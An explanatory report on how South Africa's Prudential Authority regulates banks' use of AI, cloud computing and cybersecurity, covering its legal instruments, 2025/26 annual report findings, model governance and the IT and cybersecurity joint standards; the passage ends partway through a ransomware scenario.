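# How South Africa's Prudential Authority supervises banks' use of AI, cloud services and cyber risk

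## The Prudential Authority and its powers over banks

The Prudential Authority is the South African regulator that checks whether banks, insurers and market infrastructures (such as stock exchanges and clearing houses) are financially sound. On 16 July 2026, the technology news site ITWeb reported that the regulator was stepping up its oversight of banks' AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity. *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus* (Malinga, 2026) draws on the regulator's 2025/26 annual report and mentions new standards on cybersecurity and cloud computing and a first national survey of AI use.

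Those items differ considerably in legal force. A bank that ignores the cybersecurity standard breaks the law. The cloud document is a "joint communication", which Malinga first counts among the new standards and later in the article describes as guidance. The survey gathered information but set no rules. How much oversight has tightened depends on the legal force of each document and on how supervisors use it.

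### Two regulators and a central bank

Under South Africa's *Financial Sector Regulation Act* (2017), each bank answers to two regulators with different purposes. The Prudential Authority must promote the safety and soundness of financial institutions, protect customers against the risk that an institution cannot meet its obligations, and help keep the financial system stable. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers.

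If the software a bank uses to decide on loan applications underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank loses money, which is a matter for the Prudential Authority. If the software rejects applicants unfairly, the FSCA has the stronger interest. The same software can do both, which helps to explain why the two regulators have written their main technology rules together.

The third body is the South African Reserve Bank (SARB), the central bank, which is responsible for financial stability as a whole. The Prudential Authority is a separate legal person but operates inside the SARB's administration. The SARB's governor, Lesetja Kganyago, chairs the committee that oversees the Prudential Authority, and the Authority's chief executive, Nomfundo Tshazibana, is a deputy governor of the SARB. According to the Prudential Authority's annual report, the SARB paid 69% of the Authority's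 operating costs in 2025/26, about R1.3 billion, and levies and fees on the industry covered the rest.

The Act gives the South African Reserve Bank (SARB) the final decision on some questions. Neither regulator may issue an order on the ground that an institution is destabilising the financial system unless the SARB agrees or has instructed it to act. The FSCA also needs the Prudential Authority's consent before ordering a systemically important institution, meaning one whose failure could destabilise the whole system, to withdraw or change a product.

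### What binds a bank and what does not

The regulators' documents run from statutes, which bind everyone they cover, down to papers that only ask for opinions.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What follows if a bank ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Penalty, directive or High Court order; possible bans on individuals |
| Regulation | Minister of Finance | The same |
| Prudential standard | Prudential Authority | The same |
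| Joint standard | Prudential Authority and FSCA together | The same |
| Directive | Either regulator, within its own field | The same; the recipient has a legal duty to comply |
| Guidance notice | The regulator responsible for the law concerned | Nothing directly |
| Communication | Either regulator, or both together | Depends on what it contains |
| Discussion paper | Any of the authorities | Nothing |

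The consequences are alike in the upper rows because South African law treats regulations and standards as "financial sector laws", so a breach of a standard is itself a breach of the law. The Prudential Authority can then impose an administrative penalty, order the bank to fix the breach, or ask the High Court to enforce compliance, which the Act allows even where another remedy exists. It can also bar an individual who has materially contravened the law from holding a key position in a financial institution, or from providing specified services to one under an outsourcing contract.

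Standards matter most for technology because they are the binding rules that the regulators can write themselves. Under section 105 of the *Financial Sector Regulation Act*, a prudential standard must serve at least one of a few aims, such as keeping institutions safe and sound or reducing financial crime. The regulator first publishes a draft, with a statement of why it is needed and what effect it should have, and allows at least six weeks for comment. After considering the comments, it submits the standard to Parliament for at least 30 days while Parliament is in session. If it then wants to make material changes, it must start again. A binding standard on AI would therefore take at least ten weeks from its first published draft, and probably much longer. If delay would harm customers or the financial system, the regulator can shorten the comment period to seven days.

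The Act requires the regulator to submit a standard to Parliament and to take account of any deliberations, but it does not require a vote. The Prudential Authority nonetheless wrote in its annual report that Parliament had "approved" the cybersecurity standard.

A directive is as binding as a standard and ranks below it in the table only because it is usually narrower. The Prudential Authority can send one to a single bank, or to one of the bank's key people, when the bank is running its business in an unsound way or has broken, or is likely to break, a financial sector law. It can tell the bank to stop offering a product, withhold a dividend or a bonus, or remove a person from a post. Normally it must first show the bank a draft with reasons and hear its reply, though it may skip that step where delay would do harm. The Prudential Authority also issues a second kind of directive to all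 banks at once, under the older Banks Act of 1990. These directives are numbered, such as Directive 14 of 2025 on large exposures, and read much more like general rules.

Unlike directives, guidance notices "are for information, and are not binding" under the Act. A bank cannot be in breach of a guidance notice, though it may still think it wise to follow one because its supervisor wrote it. The Act also provides for interpretation rulings, which are published statements of how the regulator reads a particular provision. Once it has published a ruling, the regulator must apply the provision in that way.

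Communications are the hardest instruments to classify. The Act's provisions on standards, guidance notices, rulings and directives do not mention them, and the regulators use the label for different purposes. Joint Communication 2 of 2024 announced the cybersecurity standard, which is binding. Prudential Communication 7 of 2025 gave insurers 14 more days to submit a form. Joint Communication 2 of 2025 offers institutions guidance on reducing the risks of cloud computing. Because the label does not indicate a communication's status, readers have to check its contents.

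Discussion papers have the least legal force. At the end of 2026, the Prudential Authority, the FSCA and the SARB published one on AI that invites written submissions from financial institutions, technology providers, academics and others, as Mawson (2026) reported in *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules*. It does not require banks to change anything.

### Supervision between the rules

The Prudential Authority's staff try to understand how each bank makes its money, judge where it is weak, and spend more time where the risk is greater. Most of the Authority's contact with banks is of this kind and involves no new regulatory instrument. One department supervises the large and complex groups, and another supervises the medium and smaller banks, including local branches of foreign banks. A separate team of risk specialists supports both departments.

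Much of the Prudential Authority's information comes from regulatory returns, the standard forms in which banks report their capital, losses and outsourcing contracts. Supervisors also visit banks. In the first quarter of 2026 they visited selected banks with trading operations to see how well new rules on market risk were working, and during 2025/26 they inspected money-laundering controls on site at 13 locally registered banks. They also run thematic reviews, comparing one practice across a group of institutions.

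Each year the Prudential Authority chooses a subject that it thinks deserves extra attention, called the "flavour of the year", and discusses it with boards of directors. For 2025 it chose how institutions manage third-party providers, the outside companies that supply services a bank depends on. It met several boards and surveyed institutions whose boards it did not meet. For 2026 it chose controls against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, not AI, although the press reported that July that it was focusing more sharply on AI. AI adoption was, however, on the agenda at its annual meetings with the industry in February and March that year.

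The regulator also conducts fit-and-proper assessments of whether directors, executives and other key persons have the skill, experience and integrity for their posts, including checks on criminal records and adverse press coverage. It carried out 577 of these assessments for banks in 2025/26. They may be one of its more useful tools for supervising technology, because they give it a say in whether a bank's senior people include anyone who understands the bank's systems.

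If the regulator reasonably suspects a breach, it can appoint investigators, who may question people under oath, demand documents and search premises, usually with consent or a warrant. It considered 166 referrals for non-compliance during the year, across all the sectors it supervises, with outcomes ranging from cautions to fines. For example, it imposed a penalty of R3.61 million on African Bank and its holding company for reporting changes of key persons late and submitting a return late. It also imposed a penalty of R100,000 on NASASA, a small cooperative, partly for breaching prudential standards.

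The annual report lists seven such penalties under financial sector laws, and none of the short descriptions mentions cybersecurity, IT systems or AI. Banks and insurers may have complied with the rules in these areas, or the regulator may not yet have enforced them; the list doesn't show which. Institutions can challenge penalties at the Financial Services Tribunal, which in one case set aside the findings behind a R1.9 million penalty against an insurer.

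### Twenty-six banks, five of which matter most

At the end of March 2026 the Prudential Authority supervised 26 banks, 15 of them locally registered and 11 of them branches of foreign banks. Together they had assets of R9,075 billion. The five largest held 89.95% of that, slightly more than a year before. The foreign branches held 5.65%, which leaves 4.40% for the other ten local banks put together. (Mutual and cooperative banks come on top of the 26, but they are tiny.)

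If one of the five large banks could not process payments for two days, its customers could not pay rent or wages. Customers of other banks would also be affected, because money due to them from accounts at that bank would not arrive, and businesses waiting for that money might miss their own payments. The bank's customers could hardly switch to another bank in the meantime. The average large bank holds about 18% of the sector's assets, roughly four times as much as the ten smaller local banks combined, so the smaller banks could not take over its business at short notice.

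South African banks had a total capital ratio of 17.91% in March 2026, well above the minimum, and systemically important banks must hold extra capital. Capital is the traditional defence and absorbs losses, but it cannot restart a payment system. Supervisors have therefore come to treat operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep critical services running through a disruption, as a subject in its own right.

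Share of assets is only a rough guide to how many people an outage would affect. A supervisor can also watch five large banks more closely than fifty mid-sized ones, and large banks can presumably afford better engineers. However, the five may share weak points. Most institutions told the Prudential Authority that they rely heavily on one supplier, or a few, for critical operations. If several large banks use the same supplier, its failure would disrupt them all at the same time.

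Under the Act, the SARB can direct the Prudential Authority to impose requirements on systemically important institutions, including on how they manage risk. If a crisis has begun or is imminent, the governor can, after consulting the finance minister, declare a systemic event and instruct the regulators on how to use their powers.

### AI, agents and model risk

The biggest banks also appear to be the furthest along with AI. In a 2025 speech on the South African Reserve Bank's website, Tshazibana said the four largest banks and the two largest insurers were leading. The speech cites a March 2024 news article for this, which is fairly weak evidence, but the claim fits what one would expect from the firms with the most data and money.

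AI is software that does work that would otherwise require human judgement, such as spotting a fraudulent payment. *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector* (2025), a joint publication of the Prudential Authority and the FSCA, includes both machine learning and generative AI. Machine learning software, which banks have used for years, works out its own rules from past data, while an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content, and a familiar example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

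An AI agent also carries out actions. A chatbot might draft a reply to a customer who disputes a charge, while an agent could look up the transaction, decide the case and refund the money. In February, *AI reshapes South African banks' investment priorities* (Moyo, 2026) reported that South African banks were increasingly turning their attention to agents. This matters to a supervisor because a person can catch a bad draft before it goes out, but an agent may have moved the money before anybody looks.

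In banking, a model is a calculation that turns data into an estimate, and model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or used wrongly. With the Prudential Authority's approval, a bank may use its own models to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default, and these estimates help determine how much capital it must hold. If a model underestimates defaults, the bank holds too little capital and may not find out until the loans go bad. Misusing a sound model can do similar damage, for instance if a bank builds it on data from salaried borrowers and then applies it to street traders. The Prudential Authority has been reviewing how banks build and check these credit models. Its approval power covers models that set capital, so a customer-service chatbot or a payments agent does not need that approval, even if its mistakes cost the bank money.

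## What the 2025/26 annual report says about technology risk

The Prudential Authority published its conclusions from that review of credit models in its 2025/26 annual report, along with its supervisors' observations on banks' boards, fraud, IT outages and data. The report covers 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 and was online by 29 June 2026, more than two weeks before Malinga's 16 July story about stricter AI scrutiny.

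Most of the technology measures in the report are older still. The binding rules on IT governance took effect on 15 November 2024 and those on cybersecurity on 1 June 2025. The two regulators issued their cloud communication in July 2025. The Prudential Authority dates its AI survey to November 2025, but in the previous annual report the Prudential Authority (2025) had already written that it ran the survey during 2024 and was analysing the answers. November 2025 is probably when the findings came out. Banks reading the report in July 2026 would have found no new requirements on AI, cloud or cybersecurity.

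On the web page that presents the report, the Prudential Authority (2026) highlights two achievements, neither of them about technology. It had finished introducing Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and South Africa had left the "greylist" of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. The page does not mention AI. In his foreword to the report, Kganyago lists AI-linked cyber threats among global worries, along with debt, geopolitics, climate change and "frothy asset markets". None of the regulator's seven strategic objectives mentions technology, although one of them, strengthening the supervision of banks, could well include it.

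### What supervisors found at banks

The Prudential Authority is concerned about boards partly because banking groups have become more complex. South African groups have been expanding elsewhere in Africa, restructuring and absorbing acquisitions, which makes them harder to control. Their models have also become more intricate, and the Prudential Authority points to "the swift adoption of new technologies requiring different skills at these levels", meaning among directors and senior managers. For example, a director with thirty years in corporate lending may not know what to ask about a fraud-detection model that keeps blocking honest customers.

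The Prudential Authority wrote that "skills gaps in key risk and control functions persisted across some banks". Retirements are making the gaps worse, and experienced replacements are scarce, especially in banks' operations elsewhere in Africa. Control functions such as compliance and internal audit exist to catch the mistakes of the people who run the business, so a gap there can leave a board's misunderstanding uncorrected. The regulator didn't say how many banks were affected or which skills were missing, so the gaps could be in AI expertise or simply in compliance staff. It had also reported skills gaps and thin succession plans at banks a year earlier.

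On fraud the language is stronger. Supervisors saw "a significant escalation in digital fraud, both in scale and sophistication". They list several methods:

- **Social engineering:** tricking a person into handing over money or a password.
- **Account takeover:** using a real customer's account without permission.
- **Synthetic identity fraud:** inventing a person from a mixture of real and false details, who can then open an account or borrow.
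- **Payment fraud and insider-enabled fraud:** the second of these relies on help from a bank's own staff.

Deepfakes, fabricated audio or video of real people, make these methods more convincing. For example, a caller using a finance director's cloned voice might persuade a clerk to release a payment. The Prudential Authority also says that the wide availability of generative AI and "fraud-as-a-service", the sale of ready-made criminal tools and services, has made it easier for less skilled people to commit fraud. Banks have responded by strengthening their AI-based fraud detection.

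The regulator judged that digital fraud had escalated, but published no figures for it and no estimate of how much involved AI. External fraud and failures in processing transactions were the main sources of banks' operational losses during the year, as in the previous report.

The annual report is just as imprecise about outages. During 2025, "a moderate number of material IT outages" hit digital channels, payments and core banking systems, the central software that keeps customers' accounts. The regulator doesn't define "moderate", name the banks or say how long any outage lasted. It attributes the outages to weak change management (the testing and approval needed before altering a live system) at some banks, and to fragile infrastructure or too little oversight of suppliers at others. Yet it describes banks' recovery capabilities as "robust", which suggests that they were better at restoring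 systems than at preventing failures.

Institutions' questionnaire answers also suggest that they manage some technology risks better than others. The sector's management of IT risk had improved overall, with IT governance the most mature area and new technologies the least. The Prudential Authority used these results to set its priorities for 2026. However, it sent out no IT questionnaire in 2025, so the answers probably date from 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then.

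The report's longest list of faults concerns data. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has a set of principles, known as BCBS 239, for how a bank should gather and report risk figures from across its group. To find out how much it has lent to one property company, for example, a bank may have to add up loans from several divisions and countries, and do it quickly if the company is about to fail. The Prudential Authority credits banks with notable progress on this, but it also found weak quality checks, slow fixes and recurring problems.

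Many of the faults arise because banks lack a "single source of truth", an agreed place from which everyone takes the same figure. If one division counts a loan as overdue after 30 days and another after 90, the sum of their overdue loans means little. Data lineage, the record of where a figure came from and how each system changed it, is also fragmented. Staff then reconcile figures by hand and may be unable to reproduce a total they reported earlier.

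Old systems that do not connect with one another add to these problems. When banks replaced such systems, poor oversight sometimes left mismatches between historical and new data. The regulator does not link this finding to AI, but a mismatch can distort an AI model's lending decisions even if the model itself is sound, because the model learns from historical records and then scores applicants on new ones.

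Supervisors also rely on banks' data. Most medium and smaller banks still calculated their capital for operational risk largely by hand, and supervisors found that figures in their operational-risk returns did not match their balance-sheet and income-statement returns. Weak IT systems at cooperative banks, which are tiny, delayed the discovery of breaches of prudential rules.

The previous report described several of these data problems, including too much manual work, ageing data warehouses and unclear ownership. The Prudential Authority is now developing a methodology for data management, partly because it has recently seen more gaps in data quality. The methodology would extend the Authority's attention from risk reports to all critical data. The Authority hasn't said whether the methodology will become a binding rule.

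### The review of credit-model governance

The governance review covers banks that set their credit-risk capital with their own models, under what regulators call the internal ratings-based approach. Supervisors look at who builds the models, who checks them, and whether the checks work, so they can judge whether the bank would notice if a model went wrong. Approving a model, by contrast, involves examining the model itself.

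A bank normally checks its models in several layers. Developers build and document the model. A validation unit then tests it, for instance by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Internal audit, which reports to the board, examines whether the developers and validators did their jobs properly.

The Prudential Authority found that banks' management of model risk was maturing, in line with international practice, and that credit risk was the most mature area. But banks put their model-risk and validation units in very different places within the organisation, and the regulator warned that some structures could compromise the independence of validation. It gave no example, but one might be a validation unit that reports to the executive whose division built the model. Rejecting the model would then create extra work for the validators' own boss, and perhaps a higher capital requirement.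 The regulator did not report any case of a validator approving a bad model under pressure.

Banks' internal auditors also differed in their capacity and skill for this work and in how they approached it. As a result, a clean audit may not mean the same thing at every bank, and the regulator questioned how dependable the work was. This matters because a supervisor cannot retest every model and has to rely partly on banks' own checks.

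AI was part of the reason for the review. When the Prudential Authority described the start of the review in its 2024/25 report, it noted the growing use of machine learning in fraud analytics, lending decisions and debt collection. It warned that such models could absorb bias from their data or overfit, meaning they learn the quirks of past data so closely that they predict new cases badly. It planned to look at "regulatory and non-regulatory models", so the review could have reached well beyond the models used to set capital.

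When the regulator described the review a year later, the only models it mentioned were credit-risk capital models. It said governance was getting stronger in other risk areas but reported no separate finding on machine learning. The review therefore does not show whether banks that carefully validate their capital models do the same for the AI they use to block payments or pursue debtors. Independent checking may be weakest for those AI models, since no regulator has to approve them.

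The planned result also changed. In 2024/25 the Prudential Authority wrote that the reviews might lead to a "tier 3" instrument, a category that includes binding directives as well as non-binding guidance notes. In 2025/26 it said that it intended to publish a discussion paper on its findings, to make banks' practices more consistent. It does not appear to have published that paper by early December 2026. (The discussion paper on AI that came out at the end of the year is a separate document.)

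A discussion paper can still lead to regulatory guidance. The Prudential Authority issued one on credit-risk models in 2021 and followed it with a guidance note, *Matters related to the credit risk models of banks* (2022), which sets out what banks should consider when they develop, validate and monitor these models. The note is not binding, but the regulator uses it to assess applications to change a model, so a bank that disregards it may struggle to get its next change approved.

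The regulator appears to want to treat AI in a similar way. In 2026 it replied to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The Prudential Authority suggested that institutions keep inventories of their AI and document it as they do other models, recording each system's purpose, design, limitations and validation results. It also wanted risk managers, IT staff, data scientists, compliance officers and business managers to review AI projects together. These suggestions were for an international document and placed no duty on South African banks.

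### The report in the press

Malinga's article covers the right subjects but gives technology more prominence than the regulator's report does, partly through its quotations. Three passages it quotes as the regulator's words do not appear in the report's main text. One begins "Effective supervision increasingly depends on understanding how financial institutions operate" and later mentions the technologies behind their businesses. The nearest sentence in the report describes effective supervision as a comprehensive view of institutions "based on an understanding of their business models" and does not mention technology.

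The other two passages concern the barriers to AI adoption and the effect of digital transformation on banks' risks. The passage on barriers is close in substance to the report, in which the Prudential Authority lists regulatory uncertainty, skills shortages and governance challenges among the constraints that its AI survey found. The Authority does not rank them "among the biggest", as the article does. That wording may come from another statement by the regulator, but the article attributes it to the report.

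The article changes the meaning of another quotation. The regulator wrote, "Supervision thus focused on whether boards and senior management could maintain effective governance", but the article quotes this as "Supervisory engagement should focus on whether boards and senior management can maintain effective governance". The original describes what supervisors did over the past year, while the altered version reads like a new instruction.

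The previous year's annual report covered much the same subjects. In July 2025 Mawson (2025), in *SARB's Prudential Authority plays tech catch-up*, reported that the 2024/25 report dealt with AI, cloud computing and cyber risk, along with crypto assets. Little more than a year later the press presented a similar programme of work as strict, but Mawson's article presented it as slow. Mark Walker of the research firm IDC welcomed the work but said the regulator was "coming to the game late". Adrian Schofield, a technology commentator, worried that time spent on frameworks of principles would delay measures that actually prevent harm.

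### How far oversight had tightened

A regulator can tighten its oversight by writing new rules or by examining banks more closely under existing ones. The plans in the 2024/25 report are a fair standard for judging the Prudential Authority's work on new rules, because they show what it expected to do.

| Plan in the 2024/25 report | Position in the 2025/26 report |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity standard to take effect on 1 June 2025 | In force since that date |
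| Cloud communication in the first half of 2025, as an interim measure | Out in July 2025; no date for a permanent rule |
| AI survey results in 2025 | Results out; a consultation paper to follow |
| Standard on third-party risk for all supervised institutions | No progress reported |
| Possible regulatory instrument on model governance | Discussion paper planned |

The cybersecurity standard is the only binding rule in the table that took effect, and the regulators had set its effective date before the reporting year began. The report contains no rule on AI, and its only item on cloud computing is the communication. Both reports describe banks' use of AI in much the same way, mentioning "AI, robotics and smart embedded devices" in nearly identical sentences.

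Since 1 July 2025, the Basel reforms have required banks to use a single formula, in place of four earlier methods, to calculate the capital they hold against operational losses, which include losses from fraud, processing errors and failed systems. Beforehand, the regulator estimated that the new framework would raise banks' risk-weighted exposure for operational risk, the amount on which it bases their minimum capital, by about 20%. Together with the other Basel changes, this would require about R6 billion more capital across the sector. The formula has no separate charge for AI, but it makes banks hold more capital against the kind of loss that a failed system can cause. This is a more tangible tightening than most of the items in the news story.

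The Prudential Authority does not report how many technology inspections it carried out, so it is difficult to judge how closely supervisors examined banks on technology. It does report 22 on-site money laundering inspections of banks and insurers, the same number as in the previous year. Money laundering is also its focus topic for 2026, so institutions must show what controls they have and how they judge whether those controls work.

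The timing helps to explain the choice. South Africa left the greylist in October 2025 after more than two and a half years, and its next international evaluation falls in 2026 and 2027. A return to the list would affect every bank in the country. The regulator may still consider AI important, but if AI were its main worry, it could have made that the subject of its discussions with boards.

The focus on money laundering will still lead supervisors to examine banks' software. During 2025/26 Absa, one of the large banks, received a R10 million penalty, partly because it had not attended to alerts from its automated transaction-monitoring system within 48 hours. Such systems flag suspicious payments for staff to investigate. A bank that used AI to sort the alerts would presumably have to show that the AI was not discarding important ones. Supervisors can already penalise a bank for how it runs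 automated money-laundering controls, without any rule on AI.

The report's best evidence that the Prudential Authority is paying closer attention to AI is a round of industry meetings in February and March 2026, whose agenda included AI, third-party risk and money laundering. The regulator describes the meetings as a two-way dialogue but does not say whether it asked banks to do anything about AI.

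Stronger evidence came just after the reporting year ended, in a communication to all supervised institutions titled *Preparing for Frontier AI and AI-Accelerated Cyber Risk*, which the Prudential Authority had published online by 24 April 2026. Its starting point was Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that could find serious software flaws and write working attacks on them by itself. Such a model leaves banks less time to repair a flaw before someone exploits it, and banks that use the same software could be attacked at the same time.

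In the communication, the regulator says it expects banks to start by fixing the flaws that attackers can most easily exploit, automate their detection and response, and monitor their own use of AI. It expects boards to make sure the bank has agreed in advance who may decide to contain an attack, which could mean shutting down a service that customers are using. The regulator wrote that its supervision was moving from awareness of the risk to "execution, operational resilience, and effective decision-making". It created no new rule and called the existing cybersecurity standard the "cornerstone" of its expectations. But banks that received the list can expect questions about it at their next supervisory meeting, so the communication is better evidence of "tightening" than anything in the annual report.

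In August the Prudential Authority (2026) published its list of surveys and questionnaires for the 2026/27 financial year, in Prudential Communication 13 of 2026. The list includes the questionnaires on IT risk and cybersecurity, which were paused in 2025. According to the list, the regulator is also developing a joint standard on operational risk and operational resilience, which would bind banks once in force. The 18 entries include surveys on risk culture, crypto assets and nature-related risk, but none on AI. The regulator can still send banks ad hoc requests for information at any time.

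## The binding rules on IT governance and cybersecurity

Banks must already comply with two joint standards on technology. The IT standard, which covers governance and risk management, took effect in November 2024, and the cybersecurity standard took effect in June 2025. According to Moonstone's *Financial institutions urged to prioritise cyber resilience as Joint Standard takes effect* (2025), a news report from a South African compliance firm, the IT standard sets requirements for governance and policy, and the cybersecurity standard sets the minimum technical controls to support them.

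The legal text of the IT standard is the Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority's *Joint Standard 1 of 2023* (2023). The cybersecurity standard is Joint Standard 2 of 2024. The Prudential Authority's annual report mistakenly calls the IT standard Joint Standard 4 of 2023, probably because the notice that announced it was the two authorities' *Joint Communication 4 of 2023* (2023).

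The regulators published the first draft of the cybersecurity standard on 15 December 2021. It drew more than 300 comments from 36 respondents, and a revised draft a year later drew more than 250 from 23, according to the regulators' consultation report, *Joint Standard on Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Requirements for Financial Institutions* (Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority, 2023). The standard took effect almost three and a half years after the first draft. At that pace, an AI standard first drafted in January 2027 would bind banks from mid-2030.

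Institutions had 12 months to prepare, but sources differ on when that period began. In the consultation report, the regulators counted from publication, which came in May 2024, so the period ended in May 2025. Moonstone's *Cybersecurity Joint Standard* (2024) counted from 1 June 2025, which would have given institutions until June 2026. The regulators' version is more likely to be right, because the standard is their own and their period ends at about the time it took effect. The period has ended on either count.

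### Who must comply

The IT standard covers banks and insurers, the companies that control them, local branches of foreign banks, mutual banks, market infrastructures, managers of collective investment schemes and some other investment firms. The cybersecurity standard covers all of these, plus pension funds and their administrators, credit rating agencies, dealers in over-the-counter derivatives and some fund administration firms, according to Moonstone's *New IT and cyber incident reporting template now in effect*.

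A bank must also deal with IT risks in its subsidiaries and branches, including those abroad. This rule is demanding for South African groups that are short of experienced managers elsewhere in Africa.

The IT standard does not list cooperative banks among the institutions it covers, although the Prudential Authority supervises them and has found weak IT systems there. It does not list suppliers either, so a cloud host or an AI company has no duties of its own under the standard, and the regulators oversee it through the bank. They told institutions that the cybersecurity standard covers all third parties with access to an institution's information assets, and that the institution stays responsible for outsourced work. If a supplier fails, the bank answers to the regulator and has to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover its losses.

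Small institutions have to meet the same standards, but can do so more simply. Under the IT standard, they must apply the requirements in a way that reflects their "nature, size, complexity and risk profile". What counts as "appropriate", "adequate" or "regular" also depends on the institution. A large bank might need staff watching its network around the clock, while a small mutual bank might satisfy the same clause with a monitoring service and someone on call. But where the standard requires a task "at least annually", both banks must do it every year.

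Smaller firms had worried in particular about vulnerability assessments, which look for weaknesses in systems, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the firm's permission. The regulators answered that they would use their discretion and "possibly light touch regulation". They refused to extend the preparation period for everyone, but invited small institutions to apply for extensions, giving reasons and a timetable.

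This flexibility spares a small bank from building the defences of a large one. But neither the text nor the regulators' answers set out which controls a bank of a given size needs, so the bank is left unsure what would be enough and may find out only when a supervisor disagrees with its judgement.

### What boards must do

The governing body, which at a bank is the board of directors, is ultimately responsible for compliance. Under the IT standard, the board must approve the bank's IT strategy and its framework for managing IT risk, and define who is responsible for what. It must receive regular reports on the most severe risks and what managers have done about them, along with an overall profile of the bank's IT risk.

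The bank must also have a function or department for IT risk that is accountable to the board. Its head must belong to senior management and have the necessary skills and experience. IT staff, contractors and service providers need technical knowledge and must be "fit and proper". The standard does not require directors to have technical knowledge, so a board could satisfy the clause on approval even if none of its members understood the IT strategy they approved. The Prudential Authority might still object through its separate assessments of directors.

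A bank must notify the regulator if it discovers that it has departed from its IT strategy in a way that may break the standard or another law on IT risk. This gives boards a reason to write their strategies carefully, because a vague strategy is difficult to defend, even though it is also difficult to depart from.

The board may delegate cybersecurity work as it sees fit but remains accountable to the regulators. During the consultation, institutions asked whether information security would have to stop reporting to the chief information officer, the executive who runs IT. The regulators replied that the standard requires "additional reporting lines". With these, a security chief who thinks a new banking app is unsafe can tell someone other than the executive who wants to launch it.

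### Controls and tests

Much of the IT standard makes ordinary good practice legally binding. Banks must keep an up-to-date inventory of their IT assets and a register of critical operations. They must log activity on critical systems so that staff can find and correct faults. They must also keep development and testing separate from live systems, and record, test and approve every change to an IT system.

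Several tasks come with a minimum frequency:

| Task under the IT standard | At least |
|---|---|
| Review the action plans behind the IT strategy | Every quarter |
| Review the IT strategy | Every year |
| Review the IT risk management framework | Every year |
| Train staff and contractors who have access to IT systems | Every year |
| Test whether backups can restore data | Every year |
| Test and review the IT resilience plan | Every year |

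The resilience plan sets out how the bank would maintain or restore critical services after a serious disruption. The bank must test the plan against the failure of individual systems and the complete loss of its main site. It needs a recovery site in a different place. If its systems are linked to particular service providers, it must test recovery with them, or notify the regulator if significant risks make a joint test impossible.

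For each critical service, the bank sets two targets. The recovery time objective is how long the service may stay down, and the recovery point objective is how much data the bank can accept losing. A bank might set targets for card payments that require it to restore service within two hours and lose no more than the last five minutes of transactions. Because the standard sets no figures, a bank that took eight hours to restore a service could meet its target, while one that took two hours and ten minutes could miss a stricter target despite serving its customers better.

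The cybersecurity standard covers technical defences in more detail. Basani Mabaso, a senior cybersecurity risk analyst at the Prudential Authority, played a key role in developing it. Moonstone reported that she divided these defences into seven areas in a talk at an industry conference. An institution must identify its most important information, protect it, detect intruders, respond and recover, follow current threats, test its controls and learn from incidents.

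Identifying critical systems can be difficult. Mabaso recalled organisations that told her they had classified everything as important, which left them no basis for deciding what to protect first. Once an organisation has identified its critical systems, more specific controls apply to them, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of a password. The standard also covers encryption and privileged accounts, whose users have unusually wide powers over a system.

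Institutions objected to several of these requirements during the consultation. They asked for the independent review of their cybersecurity framework to be every three years instead of annually. The regulators refused, but allowed a bank's own internal auditors to do the review. Institutions also said that they could not always test a security patch (a fix for faulty software) before installing it. The regulators replied that without testing, a firm could hardly know how a patch would affect its systems.

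That answer dates from 2023, before models such as Claude Mythos Preview shortened the time banks have to fix vulnerabilities. A bank that spends two weeks testing a patch may now be exposed to attack for that time, but if it installs the patch at once, it risks breaking its own payment system. The best solution is to test faster, which depends on automation and a realistic copy of the live systems. The IT standard already requires test environments that adequately reflect the live ones, so a bank that has complied should find it easier to patch quickly.

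### Where the rules reach AI

Neither standard mentions AI, but the IT standard applies to AI systems because it defines software broadly, as programs and supporting documentation that "enable and facilitate use of any computing device". Its definition of an information asset includes "any piece of data", which would cover the records a bank uses to train a model.

A bank must therefore include its AI systems in its inventory. It must define what a system should do before buying or building it, and test that it will "perform as intended" before putting it into use. Testing a chatbot is harder than testing an ordinary program, such as one that calculates interest, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question and nobody can test every question a customer might ask. The standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so the bank has to choose one.

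These rules also apply, in proportion to the risk, when a business unit acquires software without going through the IT department. If a call-centre manager subscribes to an AI service that summarises customers' calls, the bank must still put the service through its process for acquiring IT systems. This may be the most useful clause for AI, since anyone with a company credit card can sign up for such a service in minutes.

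The requirement to test and approve every change is awkward for AI that a bank rents. An AI company can update a model that runs on its own computers, and the bank's product may then behave differently even if the bank changes nothing. To comply, the bank would presumably need to use a fixed version of the model, test it frequently, or have a contract that requires notice of updates.

Another clause requires a bank to ensure that information passing between it and its customers is "accurate, reliable and complete". On a plain reading, a bank breaches this clause if its chatbot quotes the wrong early-withdrawal penalty. However, the clause appears among rules on protecting confidential data and was probably meant to cover corrupted records. The regulators could issue an interpretation ruling to settle whether it also covers chatbot errors.

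For AI agents, the rules on access matter most. An agent that can refund a disputed payment needs permission to use the payment system, much as an employee does. The IT standard requires procedures for controlling access and monitoring for anomalies, and the cybersecurity standard adds stricter management of privileged accounts. A bank that follows both would limit how much an agent can refund, and would notice if it began issuing a hundred times as many refunds as usual. If the agent comes from an outside company that can see customers' data, the cybersecurity standard also covers the bank's relationship with that company.

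The IT standard has no clause on bias or explainability. It also deals poorly with AI that fails gradually. Banks must report material incidents, but the standard defines these as a "disruption" with a severe and widespread impact. Suppose a fraud filter misses slightly more fraud each month because criminals have changed their methods. The software runs normally and no service stops, so the bank could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, even if its customers lose more money than they would in a day-long outage.

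### Ransomware through a supplier

Suppose criminals steal the password of a technician at a company that maintains a large bank's payment software. On a Friday night they use it to enter the bank's network and release ransomware, which encrypts the bank's files so that it cannot read them without a key the criminals offer to sell.

The bank should have made this difficult. Multi-factor authentication on a critical system might have made the stolen password useless, and the access rules should have kept the technician's account out of systems the technician did not need. The regulators said in the consultation that any device connecting to the network must meet the bank's minimum security standards, even if it belongs to a supplier.

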